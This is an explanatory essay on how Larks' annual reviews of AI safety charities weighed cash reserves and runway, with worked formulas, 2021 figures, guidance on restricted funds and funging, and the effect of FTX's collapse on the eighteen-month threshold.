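# Runway and cash reserves as a criterion for donating to AI safety organizations

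## Runway and reserves in Larks' reviews of AI safety organizations

A charity's runway is how long it could keep operating on the money it already has, called its reserves. Runway depends on the assumed rate of spending. An institute with $2 million and a budget of $1 million a year has two years of runway, or one year if it plans to double its spending. Some of the reserves may be restricted funds, which the charity can spend only on a purpose the donor named. For example, it cannot use a grant for a conference to pay rent.

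Runway figures are particularly useful to donors to AI safety organizations, the research institutes and small nonprofits that try to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Donors to global health can turn to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that compares programs by what they achieve per dollar. In 2016 the pseudonymous writer Larks looked for a similar comparison of AI safety organizations, found none, and wrote one. Larks posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and wrote another toward the end of each year from 2017 to 2021.

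Larks has a background in institutional investment and likened reviewing the charities to a securities analyst's job. Larks wrote for donors outside the field's social circles. The 2021 edition was meant to let someone who had ignored AI safety all year choose a charity about as well as anyone could without interviewing the researchers. In that edition, Larks also disclosed conflicts of interest, some of them confidential, and told readers to assume that these might involve any organization under review.

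### Output first, then reserves

Each review starts from the year's published research. Larks read the papers, judged how much each one added, and compared each organization's output with its budget to get a sense of its average cost-effectiveness, the good done per dollar so far. The comparison rested on Larks' judgment because nobody can directly measure how much a paper lowers the risk from AI, the way GiveWell can count years of life or an investor can count profits. Larks also weighed replaceability, meaning whether somebody with no interest in safety would have written the same paper anyway.

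An organization's budget could greatly affect Larks' assessment of it. In 2017 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that studies several kinds of catastrophe, spent about $117,000. Larks called that sum "shockingly low considering their productivity" and donated to GCRI that year.

The method favors organizations with a track record. Larks defended this by arguing that a new group should first raise money from people who know it well, and turn to less expert donors once it has results to show, much as a startup raises money privately before it sells shares to the public.

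An average, however, describes money already spent. A donor needs to know the marginal value, the good that one more donation would do, which can be very different. Suppose a large institute spends $1 million a year and produces ten good papers, at $100,000 each. It has $3 million in reserve and has already hired everyone suitable it could find. A $50,000 gift would add 18 days to its three-year runway rather than fund half a paper. A small group needs $150,000 for each paper of the same quality, so its average is worse. But it has four months of money left and is about to lose a researcher. If $50,000 keeps that researcher working at the group's usual rate, the gift funds a third of a paper.

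Evaluators say that an organization has room for more funding if it could use more money well in a given period. Even an organization that does good research may have no such room. In 2019, Larks counted the research of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center at Oxford University, among the best in the field but doubted that FHI had much need of donations, since talent seemed to limit it more than money did.

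A gift can also lead other donors to give less, which is called funging. Suppose a foundation had planned to cover the small group's shortfall, but gives $50,000 less once it hears of the gift. The group ends up no richer, and the donor has in effect paid for whatever the foundation does with the money it saved.

From 2018 on, Larks therefore added a second comparison, of reserves with budget, to get "a sense of urgency". The word fits what the figure can measure. Runway gives a rough idea of how soon an organization will need money, and leaves open how well it would spend it. A group with three months left may have nobody worth hiring, while a group with two years in the bank may have a good project that it cannot yet afford. Larks normally set reserves against the coming year's budget. (The introductions to the 2019 and 2021 editions name the budget of the year just ending, but the formula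 in the 2019 edition uses the budget for 2020.)

### How the threshold moved from a year to eighteen months

The first two editions contain no rule about reserves. In both, Larks promised to judge average cost-effectiveness first and then consider anything that might make marginal cost-effectiveness higher or lower, and did so case by case. None of the organizations that Larks asked to check the 2016 draft said it did not want more donations, so asking them did little to show which ones needed money.

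In 2016, Larks considered a new organization with a large first grant, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The computer scientist Stuart Russell had just founded it at the University of California, Berkeley, and it started with more than $5 million. Larks advised donors to wait, reasoning that if CHAI could not produce a substantial amount of research within a year with that much money, more would hardly help, and if it could, donors would then have some work to judge. Larks allowed for one exception, a threshold effect, in which $6 million would attract a critical mass of talented people and $5.9 million would not.

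A year later, Larks thought CHAI's research was good and its team promising, but did not donate because CHAI was not looking for money. The 2017 edition also records that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge would have to raise funds to survive once its grants ran out in 2019, which describes its runway without using the term. Larks had not yet calculated a runway figure for each organization or said how much runway was too much.

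Both came in 2018, under a new heading, "Financial Reserves". Larks briefly explained why charities like to hold reserves and why donors would rather they held less, then declined to give "full credence" to charities that said they needed more funding because they wanted "more than a year of runway in the bank". Larks wrote that a year should give a charity "plenty of time to raise more funding".

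Larks' rule discounts only appeals for larger reserves. As worded, it does not apply to a charity with fourteen months of runway that wanted money to hire two researchers.

A reader objected in the comments that a charity that raises its money in one annual drive and holds twelve months of runway will come close to bankruptcy every year. The reader granted that most organizations could probably find money in less than twelve months if they did nothing else, but thought that being free of that worry was worth something. With eighteen months of runway, the reader argued, a charity whose annual drive went badly would still have at least six months to find a solution.

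Larks answered that charities receive money in two waves, one in December and one over the rest of the year, and that charities report their runway for the reviews just before the December wave. A charity that reports twelve months of runway could raise nothing in December or the eleven months after and still be open the following December, when donors could rescue it.

Larks and the reader were partly measuring reserves from different dates. The reader's charity has twelve months of money when its fundraising drive ends and almost none when the next one begins. Larks' charity already has twelve months of money when the drive starts. If it then raises half a year's budget in December, it enters January with about seventeen months of money and reaches the next December with six.

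Larks nevertheless conceded that this reasoning was unfair to other donors, because it meant playing "donor-of-last-resort with other December donors". A donor who holds back because the charity will survive until next year is leaving others to keep it going, and plans to step in only if they fail. Larks concluded that eighteen months might be the more reasonable threshold.

In the 2019 edition, Larks used the new number, doubting charities that wanted "much more than a 18 months or so of runway". Larks added that a charity with a year's reserves before December would also have whatever it raised that month, which left a margin of safety before the next giving season. In another new sentence, Larks conceded that charities have better reason to worry about running out of money than a company with a product to sell. Larks did not mention in that edition that the threshold had changed, or why.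 The only explanation on record is the exchange in the comments a year earlier, which is sufficient because Larks accepted the same number there.

Larks kept this position in 2020 and 2021. It is less strict than the 2018 rule and harder to apply. Larks considered a year's reserves at the start of December safe, and gave little weight to a charity's wish for a bigger cushion once it had "much more than" eighteen months "or so". A charity with fifteen months of reserves falls between the two thresholds, and one with twenty has arguably not passed the upper one.

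### How the figures appeared, and what Larks did with them

Larks described each organization's finances in prose, in a "Finances" entry after the discussion of its research. The 2018 entries vary with what the organizations were willing to share. CHAI supplied detailed accounts, for which Larks publicly thanked it. The Cambridge center supplied what Larks called very rough numbers, and FHI did not answer the emails about donations. Several organizations had their own, more elaborate calculations, but Larks used a simpler one that could apply to all of them.

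By 2019 most entries used a standard sentence, as did most in 2021. It gives the organization's recent spending, its planned spending, its cash and pledges, and a runway in years, with the warning that the calculation is "very naïve". Donors can use these figures to compare organizations, but comparisons across years need care because the formula changed between 2018 and 2019. Larks called the figures "suggestive only" in both of those editions.

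The reviews end with Larks' own donations, written in a letter-substitution cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. These donations are the best evidence of how much reserves mattered to Larks. In 2018 Larks stopped giving to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that Larks had supported for many years, mainly because of MIRI's new policy of keeping most of its research secret. MIRI's large budget and large reserves were a secondary reason. AI Impacts, a small group that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, also received nothing that year, partly because it already seemed to have enough money to try its planned expansion.

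Larks twice chose to donate to CHAI even though its reserves exceeded the threshold. In 2018, Larks estimated that CHAI held about two years of reserves, twice that edition's threshold. In 2019, its reserves exceeded even the new threshold. Larks granted that so much cash might make a donation somewhat less urgent, but decided to give again because there were few other ways to fund technical AI safety research.

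Larks did not treat a short runway as a sufficient reason to donate either. Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit that studied how to break hard questions into parts that people can check, had about half a year of reserves in 2018. Larks thought the project was very valuable but was torn about donating, and judged that Ought needed money slightly less than some other groups did.

So reserves could decide between organizations that Larks rated about equally, but a strong enough case on other grounds could outweigh them. Reserves also affected what kind of recipient Larks looked for. In 2019 Larks planned for the first time to give to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pools donations and makes grants, many of them to individual AI safety researchers. The fund could reach small projects that a private donor would never hear of, and Larks thought this especially valuable while many of the best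 large organizations were financially strong.

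## How to calculate runway, and where the figures mislead

A charity's runway in years is its cash and firm pledges divided by a chosen yearly budget. The result then needs adjusting for anything this calculation leaves out.

The division is easy once a donor has the numbers. The corrections take longer, and some of them change the answer by years.

### Two versions of the formula

In 2018, Larks used

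runway = (cash + grants) ÷ (next year's budget − committed annual funding)

and from 2019 to 2021

runway = (cash + grants) ÷ next year's budget

Larks called the result "reserves", but it is a number of years, so it is a runway in the sense used here. Committed annual funding is money a funder has promised for each year. The 2018 formula subtracts it because the charity's savings have to cover only the rest of the budget.

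Suppose a charity has $0.5 million in cash, a $0.5 million grant for the coming year, and a budget of $1 million. The later formula correctly gives $1 million ÷ $1 million, or one year. The result of the 2018 formula depends on how one counts the grant. Only subtracting it from the budget gives $0.5 million ÷ $0.5 million, which is also one year. Adding it to the cash as well counts it twice and wrongly gives $1 million ÷ $0.5 million, or two years.

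Larks did not explain how the 2018 estimates avoided counting grants twice. The two-year estimate for CHAI counted some promised but unpaid grants as reserves, and it is unclear whether Larks also subtracted any of them from CHAI's budget.

The 2018 formula works better when a grant arrives in yearly installments. Suppose the same charity's grant pays $0.5 million a year for three years. The later formula counts all $1.5 million as if it were already in the bank, and gives a runway of two years. But the charity will use up its cash in the first year and then have only half of what it needs for the second. The 2018 formula, with the grant counted once, correctly gives one year.

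A donor who knows when each payment is due doesn't need either formula. They can start with today's cash, add the income expected each month, subtract what the charity expects to spend, and see when the balance reaches zero.

### The figures for 2021

The table covers nine organizations from the 2021 edition. Four are new here: 80,000 Hours gives career advice, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) helps university research groups with hiring and other practical matters, Lightcone Infrastructure runs the discussion site LessWrong, and AI Safety Support coaches people who are starting out in the field. Reserves include pledges. The last column recalculates runway by dividing the same reserves by what each organization spent in 2021.

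| Organization | Reserves, December 2021 | 2022 budget | Stated runway (years) | Runway at 2021 spending (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $11m | $1.75m | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| MIRI | $30m | $6m | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Ought | $3.8m | $2m | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 80,000 Hours | $6.6m | $3.6m | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| GCRI | $0.6m | $0.35m | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| BERI | $2.4m | $2m | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Lightcone | $1.9m | $2m | 1 | 1.5 |
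| AI Safety Support | $0.44m | $0.65m | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| AI Impacts | $0.34m | $0.65m | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Most of the stated runways match reserves divided by annual budget. GCRI's $0.6 million ÷ $0.35 million is 1.71, and Lightcone's $1.9 million ÷ $2 million is 0.95, which Larks rounded to 1. Two differ slightly, but not by enough to matter when choosing between charities. CHAI's numbers give 6.3 years instead of 6.2, and MIRI's give exactly 5 instead of 5.2. Larks probably divided more precise numbers than the ones in the text. For example, reserves of about $31 million, or a budget of just under $5.8 million, would give MIRI's 5.2 years.

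The choice of budget matters far more. AI Safety Support had eight months of runway at its planned budget, less than the year that Larks considered safe, but more than two and a half years at its 2021 spending, well past Larks' eighteen-month threshold. Switching from planned budgets to 2021 spending also moves BERI from sixth place to last, because it planned to cut its spending while most of the others planned to grow.

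### Planned growth

Runway can vary widely depending on whether it is calculated from past or planned spending, and AI Impacts is the clearest example. In 2018 it spent around $90,000 on two part-time employees. It had just over $400,000 and planned to spend about $360,000 in 2019, with several new hires. Its money would last 1.1 years at the planned rate and more than four years at the old rate.

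Larks gave both numbers, and both are correct. A donor who wants to know whether AI Impacts could pay for its expansion needs the first, while a donor who worries that it might close needs the second, because a group that fails to raise money can choose not to hire.

A budget is also a forecast, and the reviews cover enough years to check some budgets against actual spending. At the end of 2019, Ought had $1.8 million and planned to spend $2.5 million in 2020, which gave it 0.7 years of runway. It then hired more slowly than expected, stopped its experiments with human participants, and spent $1.2 million. At that rate, its reserves would have lasted a year and a half.

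CHAI spent less than planned three years in a row:

| Year | CHAI's planned spending | CHAI's actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about $3m | $2m |
| 2020 | $2.15m | $1.65m |
| 2021 | $2.2m | $1.25m |

Larks attributed the 2020 and 2021 shortfalls to the pandemic, which cannot explain the one in 2019. Larks' 2018 estimate that CHAI had two years of runway assumed a $3 million budget, which implied reserves of roughly $6 million. CHAI spent $2 million in 2019, and at that rate the same reserves would have lasted three years.

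MIRI underestimated its spending in both 2019 and 2020. It expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019 and spent about $6 million. For 2020 it planned $6.8 million and spent $7.5 million, partly on places outside Berkeley where its researchers could live and work together during the pandemic. The 2019 budget also left out a new office that MIRI was thinking of buying, and a purchase like that can use up months of runway at once.

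So a donor cannot correct every budget by the same percentage. It is better to ask each organization what it planned to spend in the past two or three years, compare that with what it spent, and adjust the new budget accordingly.

The risk of a short runway also depends on how easily an organization can cut its costs. In 2018, many of GCRI's staff worked part-time, so Larks thought a short runway was less dangerous for GCRI than for some other organizations, though still undesirable. An institute with full-time staff and a long lease has fewer ways to cut costs.

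### Restricted funds

Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on many causes, had about $5.48 million in cash and pledges at the end of 2021. It had spent $2.1 million that year, so dividing the total by annual spending gives a runway of 2.6 years. But Rethink Priorities put its runway at about 16 months, because it could not use restricted funds to run its operations. Some of the gap may also be because it expected to spend more in 2022.

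A third figure matters to donors interested in AI. Only about $400,000 of the reserves was set aside for longtermism, Rethink Priorities' work on the long-term future, which includes AI governance. Rethink Priorities tentatively planned to spend between $1.5 million and $4 million on that work in 2022, so the $400,000 would cover about three months of the smaller budget or five weeks of the larger one. The program was not necessarily five weeks from closing, because Rethink Priorities could have added unrestricted money or grown more slowly. But a donor who saw only the 2.6-year figure would not have known that the program needed money.

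GCRI's reserves in 2020 came to 1.5 years of its planned budget. But GCRI told Larks that its core operations had closer to one year of runway, and that the money for outside collaborators would last longer.

Runway figures can also mislead when the reserves include money that an organization plans to give away. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and other large risks, received cryptocurrency worth $25 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and was using it to fund a new grant program. If a donor counts such a gift in the reserves but leaves the planned grants out of the budget, the institute will seem able to pay its own staff for decades with money it means to give away.

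### Institutes inside universities

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at Oxford, where philosophers and economists study how to do the most good, told Larks in 2019, 2020 and 2021 that runway was not really a meaningful concept for it. Oxford required GPI to have the money for a new employee's whole contract, typically four or five years, before hiring them.

Suppose an institute under these rules hires five researchers on four-year contracts, at $100,000 a year each. It needs $2 million on the day they start. Its budget is $500,000 a year, so the formula gives four years of runway, but it has already promised all of that money to the five researchers. To hire a sixth, it must raise another $400,000. For such an institute, a donor should ask how much money is left after covering every existing contract.

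Runway was hard to calculate for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) because its grants ended at different times. Larks estimated its runway at 1.25 years in 2018, but gave dates instead from 2019 on. In 2021, Larks wrote that the grants would begin to end in early 2022 and that all of them would end by mid-2024.

A single runway figure can hide the fact that grants end at different times. Suppose a center employs ten people at $100,000 a year each. Grants for three of them end in three months, and grants for the other seven end in two and a half years. The center has $1.825 million in promised money and an annual budget of $1 million, which gives 1.8 years of runway. Yet three people will lose their jobs in three months unless someone funds them, and the rules of the other grants may prevent the center from moving money to them. A donor can see this problem in a list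 of grant end dates.

### Dates, prices and mistakes

Larks did not collect all of an edition's figures on the same day. In 2018 GCRI had about $280,000, of which $250,000 came from a single gift that arrived after some other organizations had already sent Larks their figures. At its target budget of about $500,000 a year, GCRI had almost seven months of runway with the gift and about three weeks without it. Larks wondered whether counting the gift was unfair to GCRI, since every organization should look richer as the giving season goes on. To compare two charities fairly, a donor needs figures for the same date, or at least figures that are both from before December or both from after it.

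Even a correct figure goes out of date. Larks put CHAI's runway at 1.8 years in 2020 and 6.2 years in 2021, after CHAI received a grant of about $12 million from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. MIRI's runway rose from 2.1 to 5.2 years over the same period, thanks to large gifts of cryptocurrency. If a charity keeps such a gift in cryptocurrency, its runway rises and falls with the price, so a donor should find out whether the charity has sold it.

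Some errors are clerical. The 2020 edition lists CSER's spending for the previous academic year as £854,000. The 2021 edition lists the same number in dollars, which understates CSER's spending. Other numbers changed because an organization could only estimate its spending before the year was over. The 2020 edition lists BERI's spending for that year as $3.12 million, and the 2021 edition lists it as $2.8 million.

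### When there is no figure

In 2021, FHI told Larks that Oxford University had banned it from fundraising, so it could not share financial information. Larks did not know the reason for the ban. He guessed that FHI's budget was relatively large, and reported that it apparently had enough money to last until it could raise funds again, which it expected to do in the new year. A donor could infer from this that FHI would probably survive the next few weeks, but could infer very little about the years after that.

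A missing runway figure does not show whether an organization is wealthy or in need. FHI did not give Larks figures in 2020, but after the review came out it wrote that it would still appreciate donations. Larks wrote that the lack of disclosure made it very difficult to examine FHI properly. A donor can ask again, rely on someone who has seen the accounts, or judge the organization without a runway figure.

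### What to ask, and what public accounts contain

A donor who is considering a large gift can put these questions to the organization:

- How much cash do you have today, and how much do you hold in cryptocurrency or other investments?
- Which pledges do you count, and when will each payment arrive?
- How much of the total can you spend on anything you like?
- What did you plan to spend in each of the last two years, and what did you actually spend?
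- How much of next year's budget would pay for people you have not hired yet?
- When does each large grant end, and which salaries depend on it?

A donor can check some of the answers against public accounts. Most charities in the United States file a yearly return called Form 990, which anyone can read. The full version lists cash, investments and unpaid pledges, and separates donor-restricted assets from the rest. It also shows what the charity spent, so a donor can compare several years of spending with the charity's announced budgets. Charities that normally take in $50,000 a year or less can file a short notice without these figures.

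The Charity Commission for England and Wales publishes the accounts of registered charities with a yearly income above £25,000. Larger charities must show restricted and unrestricted funds separately, and the trustees' annual report must explain the charity's reserves policy, which may include a target in months.

The newest of these accounts are often about a year old in December, and can be almost two years old just before the next set appears. This is because American charities have four and a half months after their financial year ends to file, and can get a six-month extension, while charities in England and Wales have ten months. Many charities also close their books on December 31, after the December donations have come in, so their accounts will tend to show more money than Larks' figures.

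Neither kind of filing contains a budget for the coming year, so a donor still has to ask for one. Some organizations file nothing under their own name. CHAI, GPI and CSER are parts of universities, whose accounts cover thousands of other employees. In 2021 AI Impacts was a project of MIRI, which administered its money. The people who run groups like these may be the only source for their financial figures.

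## How to judge whether large reserves lower the value of a donation

Larks gave three reasons to prefer charities without large reserves. Idle money could pay for useful work now, at the same charity or another one. Future donors can pay for future work, so today's donors don't have to. And a charity that can live off its savings has less need to convince donors of its value, which Larks thought increased the risk of it "going rogue".

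### What a gift loses by waiting

The cost of idle money is easiest to see with numbers. As an illustration, suppose that a charity spends its oldest money first, so a new gift waits until the existing reserves run out. Suppose also that a gift loses 15% of its value for each year it waits. After *T* years it keeps 0.85^*T* of its value:

| Runway before the gift | Value the gift keeps |
|---|---|
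| 6 months | 92% |
| 1 year | 85% |
| 18 months | 78% |
| 2 years | 72% |
| 5 years | 44% |

The loss grows steadily with runway, with no sudden change at eighteen months, so a donor can weigh it against other differences between charities. On these numbers, a charity with two years of runway has to do 28% more good per dollar than one with six months to be an equally good choice. A charity with five years has to do about twice as much good per dollar as the one with six months. Opinions about the value of AI safety research can easily differ by more than 28%, so two years of runway should rarely decide where a donor gives, though five years often could.

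The size of a charity's reserves hardly matters if the gift changes what the charity does this year. Say a charity has $5 million in reserve and a budget of $1 million. If it receives $100,000 and hires a researcher next month whom it would not otherwise have hired, the gift starts to fund new work almost at once.

A charity with large savings may still need a gift to hire a researcher, because its savings may be restricted to something else or its board may refuse to create a post without five years' salary in hand. In the second case, a post at $100,000 a year requires a gift of $500,000, which keeps 74% of its value if the charity pays each year's salary at the start of the year. If the charity has nobody to hire, it will spend its existing savings before the gift, and the gift keeps 44% of its value. A donor can tell these cases apart by asking what the charity would do next year with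 the gift that it would not do without it.

### Short timelines

The 15% covers everything that makes a later dollar less useful, minus any interest the charity earns. In AI safety, much of it may come from the chance that the money arrives too late. A gift left unspent for five years keeps 77% of its value at a loss of 5% a year, but only 17% at a loss of 30% a year. So a donor who expects dangerous AI within a few years has much more reason to worry about large reserves than one who expects it to take decades.

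The same assumption can also be an argument for holding cash. If events are about to move fast, some of the best uses for money may appear suddenly, such as a government asking for help with an AI law it wants to pass in two months. A charity with savings can assign people to that work immediately.

The donor could also hold the money until such a chance comes up. Waiting lets the donor choose the recipient later, with better information, but the charity cannot hire anyone based on money it has not received. The decision depends on whether speed or choice matters more. For most research, which takes years anyway, keeping the choice seems worth a few weeks' delay.

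### Relying on future donors

Larks' second reason is strongest when a charity can pause between donations without much disruption. Hiring makes that difficult, because a good researcher may not leave a secure job for a post with six months of funding.

In 2018 Larks counted Oxford's rule that contracts be fully funded in advance as a drawback of giving to FHI or GPI, since it raised the effective cost of research there. In the illustration, money for a four-year contract, paid out at the start of each year, keeps about 80% of its value, roughly the same as a gift to an organization that already holds seventeen months of reserves. That is a moderate loss, but in return the researcher signs the contract, so the money behind it should not count as idle.

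Fundraising also takes time away from research. Suppose the founder of a three-person group spends a quarter of the year raising money, or about 8% of the group's working time. Another six months of reserves might halve that, saving 4%. But at 15% a year, keeping half a year's budget idle costs 7.5% of the annual budget each year. The extra reserves are worth having only if the founder's time is worth about twice the group's average, which is quite possible in a group that small.

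Some of the time spent on fundraising benefits other people (Larks, "Public Fundraising has Positive Externalities", December 2023). For example, a charity appealing to the public usually has to explain its plans and results, and anyone can then read the explanation.

### Do reserves make a charity harder to correct?

Larks' dispute with MIRI is a good test of the third reason, and it shows that one donor has little power over a charity that others are happy to fund. In 2018, when Larks stopped donating because of MIRI's secrecy, MIRI had about a year and a half of expenses in reserve. MIRI kept its secrecy policy, and by 2021 donations from other people had increased its runway to more than five years.

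In December 2020, MIRI announced that its main line of research since 2017 had not made enough progress and that it would change direction. This could count for or against large reserves. Perhaps donors would have objected sooner if they had been able to read the research. Or perhaps having two years of money made it easier for MIRI to admit the failure, which a charity with two months left would have been tempted to hide.

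Larks recognized that donors can apply too much pressure, and wrote in 2018 that researchers should not have to reveal risky findings prematurely to get funding. Donor pressure helps only if donors can tell good work from bad, which they have a fair chance of doing with published papers but little chance of doing with secret research.

### Incentives for charities

The 2018 edition also contains an argument, which Larks dropped from later editions, about what happens when donors accept a shorter runway than a charity wants.

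Suppose a charity has $1 million, spends $1 million a year, and wants two years of runway. Donors think one year is enough. The charity cuts its spending to $500,000 a year so that its money will last two years. Donors now think it needs only $500,000 in reserve, so they stop giving until it has spent the rest. The charity cuts its budget again, and the cycle repeats, with its spending falling toward zero. The donors give instead to groups that turn money into research more promptly, which Larks considered a good result.

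I doubt many charities would be that stubborn.

A sensible charity would give up its two-year target and hold only the reserves donors accept. The spiral also requires nearly all donors to share the lower threshold, and MIRI and CHAI both found donors who did not. Finally, the groups that gain the money have to do equally good work, because if the cautious charity employs the best researchers, everyone loses when it shrinks.

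A more common worry is that donors who follow the rule will penalize charities for being prudent. Suppose two charities each raise $3 million and produce equally good research, but one spends all of it while the other spends $2 million and saves the rest. A donor who looks only at reserves will choose the first. Larks compared output with spending before looking at reserves, and that comparison favors the second charity because it produced the same quality of research for less money. The second charity also keeps its savings, and donors can come back when they run low. The worry is still partly right, because charities that expect to lose donations by saving may save less than is safe.

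The rule also gives charities a reason to announce large budgets, which make their runway look shorter. A donor who compares past budgets with actual spending will catch an inflated budget, but a year late. If a charity spends the extra money and gets little for it, its output per dollar will fall.

There is little direct criticism of Larks' rule. The main example is the 2018 exchange that raised the threshold from twelve months to eighteen. Commenters on the 2021 edition asked about conflicts of interest and whether Ought's work still had much to do with AI safety, but did not discuss reserves. A charity in any field could raise the objections about prudence, budgets, contracts and fundraising. Nonprofits are often advised to keep at least three to six months of expenses in reserve, but this does not conflict with Larks' rule because it is a minimum.

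### What Larks did with the money

The conclusions of the last four reviews, once decoded, show how much weight Larks gave to reserves in practice. The table lists each organization's runway in years where the review gave or implied one. It includes the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which studied how to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale.

| Edition | Larks planned to give to | Larks did not plan to give to |
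|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CHAI (2), GCRI (0.6) | MIRI (1.5), FRI (1.5), CSER (1.25), AI Impacts (1.1), Ought (0.5) |
| 2019 | CHAI (2.2), GCRI (1.2), Ought (0.7), LTFF | MIRI (1.4) |
| 2020 | CHAI (1.8), LTFF, probably BERI | MIRI (2.1) |
| 2021 | LTFF | CHAI (6.2), MIRI (5.2), BERI (1.2) |

Of the two organizations Larks donated to in 2018, one had the longest runway in the table and the other had nearly the shortest. Larks considered FRI adequately funded with a year and a half of reserves, but donated to CHAI, which had two years. Larks found CHAI's research impressive, and it seemed to have more room for funding than FHI. Larks did not donate to Ought, which had the shortest runway.

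Larks did decide to fund Ought a year later, when its runway was slightly longer. Larks said Ought offered one of the few ways to pay directly for technical safety research.

These choices make sense if a difference of a year or so in runway matters less than a difference in quality. The 2021 edition may show that much larger reserves can outweigh quality. CHAI, which Larks had supported three years in a row, now had more than six years of runway and received nothing. Larks wrote that many of the best research organizations were companies or already had strong financing for their plans, and that others disclosed too little. Larks did not say which of these applied to CHAI, so its reserves are probably, but not certainly, the reason.

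The same edition contains Larks' best argument for reserves. Larks gave to the LTFF and wanted it "sufficiently over-funded" that skilled people could confidently make a career out of its grants. An institute could defend its savings the same way, since its researchers also want to know that they will have a job in three years.

A shared fund can provide that security more cheaply. Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance of losing their main funder in a given year. If each saves an extra year's budget, they tie up ten annual budgets. A shared fund holding two annual budgets would cover every loss in 93% of years, provided the losses are independent. If all ten groups depend on the same funder and it withdraws, the fund could cover only two of them.

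### The collapse of FTX

Eleven months after the 2021 edition, many groups did lose the same funder when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. In that edition, Larks had expected FTX's new foundation to make large and thoughtful grants. FTX's charitable Future Fund opened in February 2022 and committed about $132 million by the end of June, much of it to work on AI and other long-term risks. The day before the bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honor many of its grants.

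A charity that just met Larks' original twelve-month threshold in December 2021 and then raised nothing would have run out of money a few weeks after FTX failed. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost FTX funding, but it paused most new commitments in its programs on long-term risks. With eighteen months of reserves, the charity would have had until the middle of 2023 to find new funding. The collapse therefore supports the longer threshold, but it also shows that even eighteen months can be short when many charities need emergency funding at once.

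FTX's collapse also shows the danger of counting pledges as reserves. A charity with $1 million in cash, a $1 million pledge from FTX and an annual budget of $1 million would have had its runway cut from two years to one. If half of the cash had also come from FTX, the charity might have had to set that half aside, because a bankruptcy estate can try to recover past gifts. Effective Ventures, then the legal home of 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay FTX's estate about $27 million, as much as it had received from FTX in 2022.

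None of this proves that every charity should hold five years of reserves. A donor who had kept some money back in 2021 could have offered it a year later to whichever good group was in the most trouble. But somebody had to be holding cash, and the LTFF, the shared fund that Larks favored, told donors in August 2023 that it was unusually short of money.

Larks published no review after 2021, so no later edition shows whether the collapse changed the threshold. Later appeals by two organizations in the 2021 review show that holding reserves can lead to very different outcomes.

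Lightcone had about one year of runway in December 2021. It then received money from FTX, whose estate later sought about $5 million back. In November 2024, Lightcone asked the public for about $3 million to cover the next twelve months, explaining that changes among its funders had made it more dependent on ordinary donors. Lightcone would have used a donation made at that point almost immediately.

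MIRI had $30 million in December 2021 and did not run a fundraiser until December 2025, when it asked for $6 million. Its savings funded it through the collapse of FTX and the lean years that followed. By 2024, it had shifted its priority from the technical research it was known for to communications and policy. A donation made in December 2021 to support that research could have sat unspent for years and then funded a public campaign instead.

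## How to account for other funders, and what other donation guides do

Even when an organization has a short runway, a gift may not increase its total funding. If a foundation tops up the organization's reserves every spring, a donor who gives in December may only be saving the foundation some money. Donors can't tell this from runway alone, because it doesn't include what funders plan to do next.

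### What a $100,000 gift adds

Suppose an institute spends $1 million a year and has $500,000 in the bank, which is six months of runway. A foundation plans to give it another $500,000 in the spring. In December a donor gives $100,000, and the foundation hears about it.

| Foundation's response | Its grant | Institute's money for the year | What the gift added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives what it had planned | $500,000 | $1.1m | $100,000 |
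| Cuts its grant by half the gift | $450,000 | $1.05m | $50,000 |
| Gives only enough to cover the year's budget | $400,000 | $1m | Nothing |

The institute had six months of runway in all three cases.

In the bottom row, funging leaves the foundation with an extra $100,000 for its other grants. If the donor thinks those grants do 80% as much good per dollar as the institute, the gift keeps 80% of its value, though it is worthless if the donor thinks they do no good. Funging therefore loses little of the gift's value when the donor trusts the foundation. Michael Dickens (2024), in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, took this view of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up to distribute his donations. Dickens generally liked SFF's grants, so he did not mind freeing up some of its money.

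A large funder can also respond by giving more. *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025) records a $100,000 gift to Lightcone that SFF matched, although the donor had not known it would. The match doubles what Lightcone receives, but it increases total giving only if SFF would otherwise have kept the money. SFF capped its match of 2025 donations to MIRI at $1.3 million, while MIRI was trying to raise $6 million. If other donors were going to give more than $1.3 million anyway, one more gift did not increase the match.

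A donor can ask an organization which large funders it has applied to, when they will decide, and whether they base the size of their grants on the organization's remaining funding gap. A gift made after the decision cannot reduce this year's grant, but it may reduce next year's.

### Why Larks stopped

Larks (2022), in *Larks's Quick takes*, gave several reasons for ending the reviews on August 30, 2022. Larks doubted that a small donor had much use for such a review now that two large funders, Open Philanthropy and FTX, were funding the field, and described three kinds of organization the donor might choose. The reviews also took a lot of time, and by then Larks had many conflicts of interest and no longer needed the reviews to stay involved in the community.

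If the donor picks a large organization that these funders support, funging is nearly total, so the donor "can probably just support any". If the donor picks a large organization that the funders have rejected, there is a high chance the donor is wrong. If an organization is too small for the funders to have heard of it, Larks probably could not help the donor find it either.

The claim about supported organizations assumes that the funder will keep giving and will adjust its grants almost dollar for dollar. FTX went bankrupt ten weeks later, and its grantees then badly needed other donations.

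The warning about rejected organizations is reasonable when the funder turned them down on merit. But by the end of 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation behind more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, had stopped funding several whole categories of work. These included many Republican-leaning think tanks and groups from the rationality community, such as Lightcone and MIRI. Lightcone said that many of its former funders still thought its work was good value but faced political or institutional constraints. A charity has an interest in saying this, but a donor who can confirm it should treat the rejection as weak evidence about quality.

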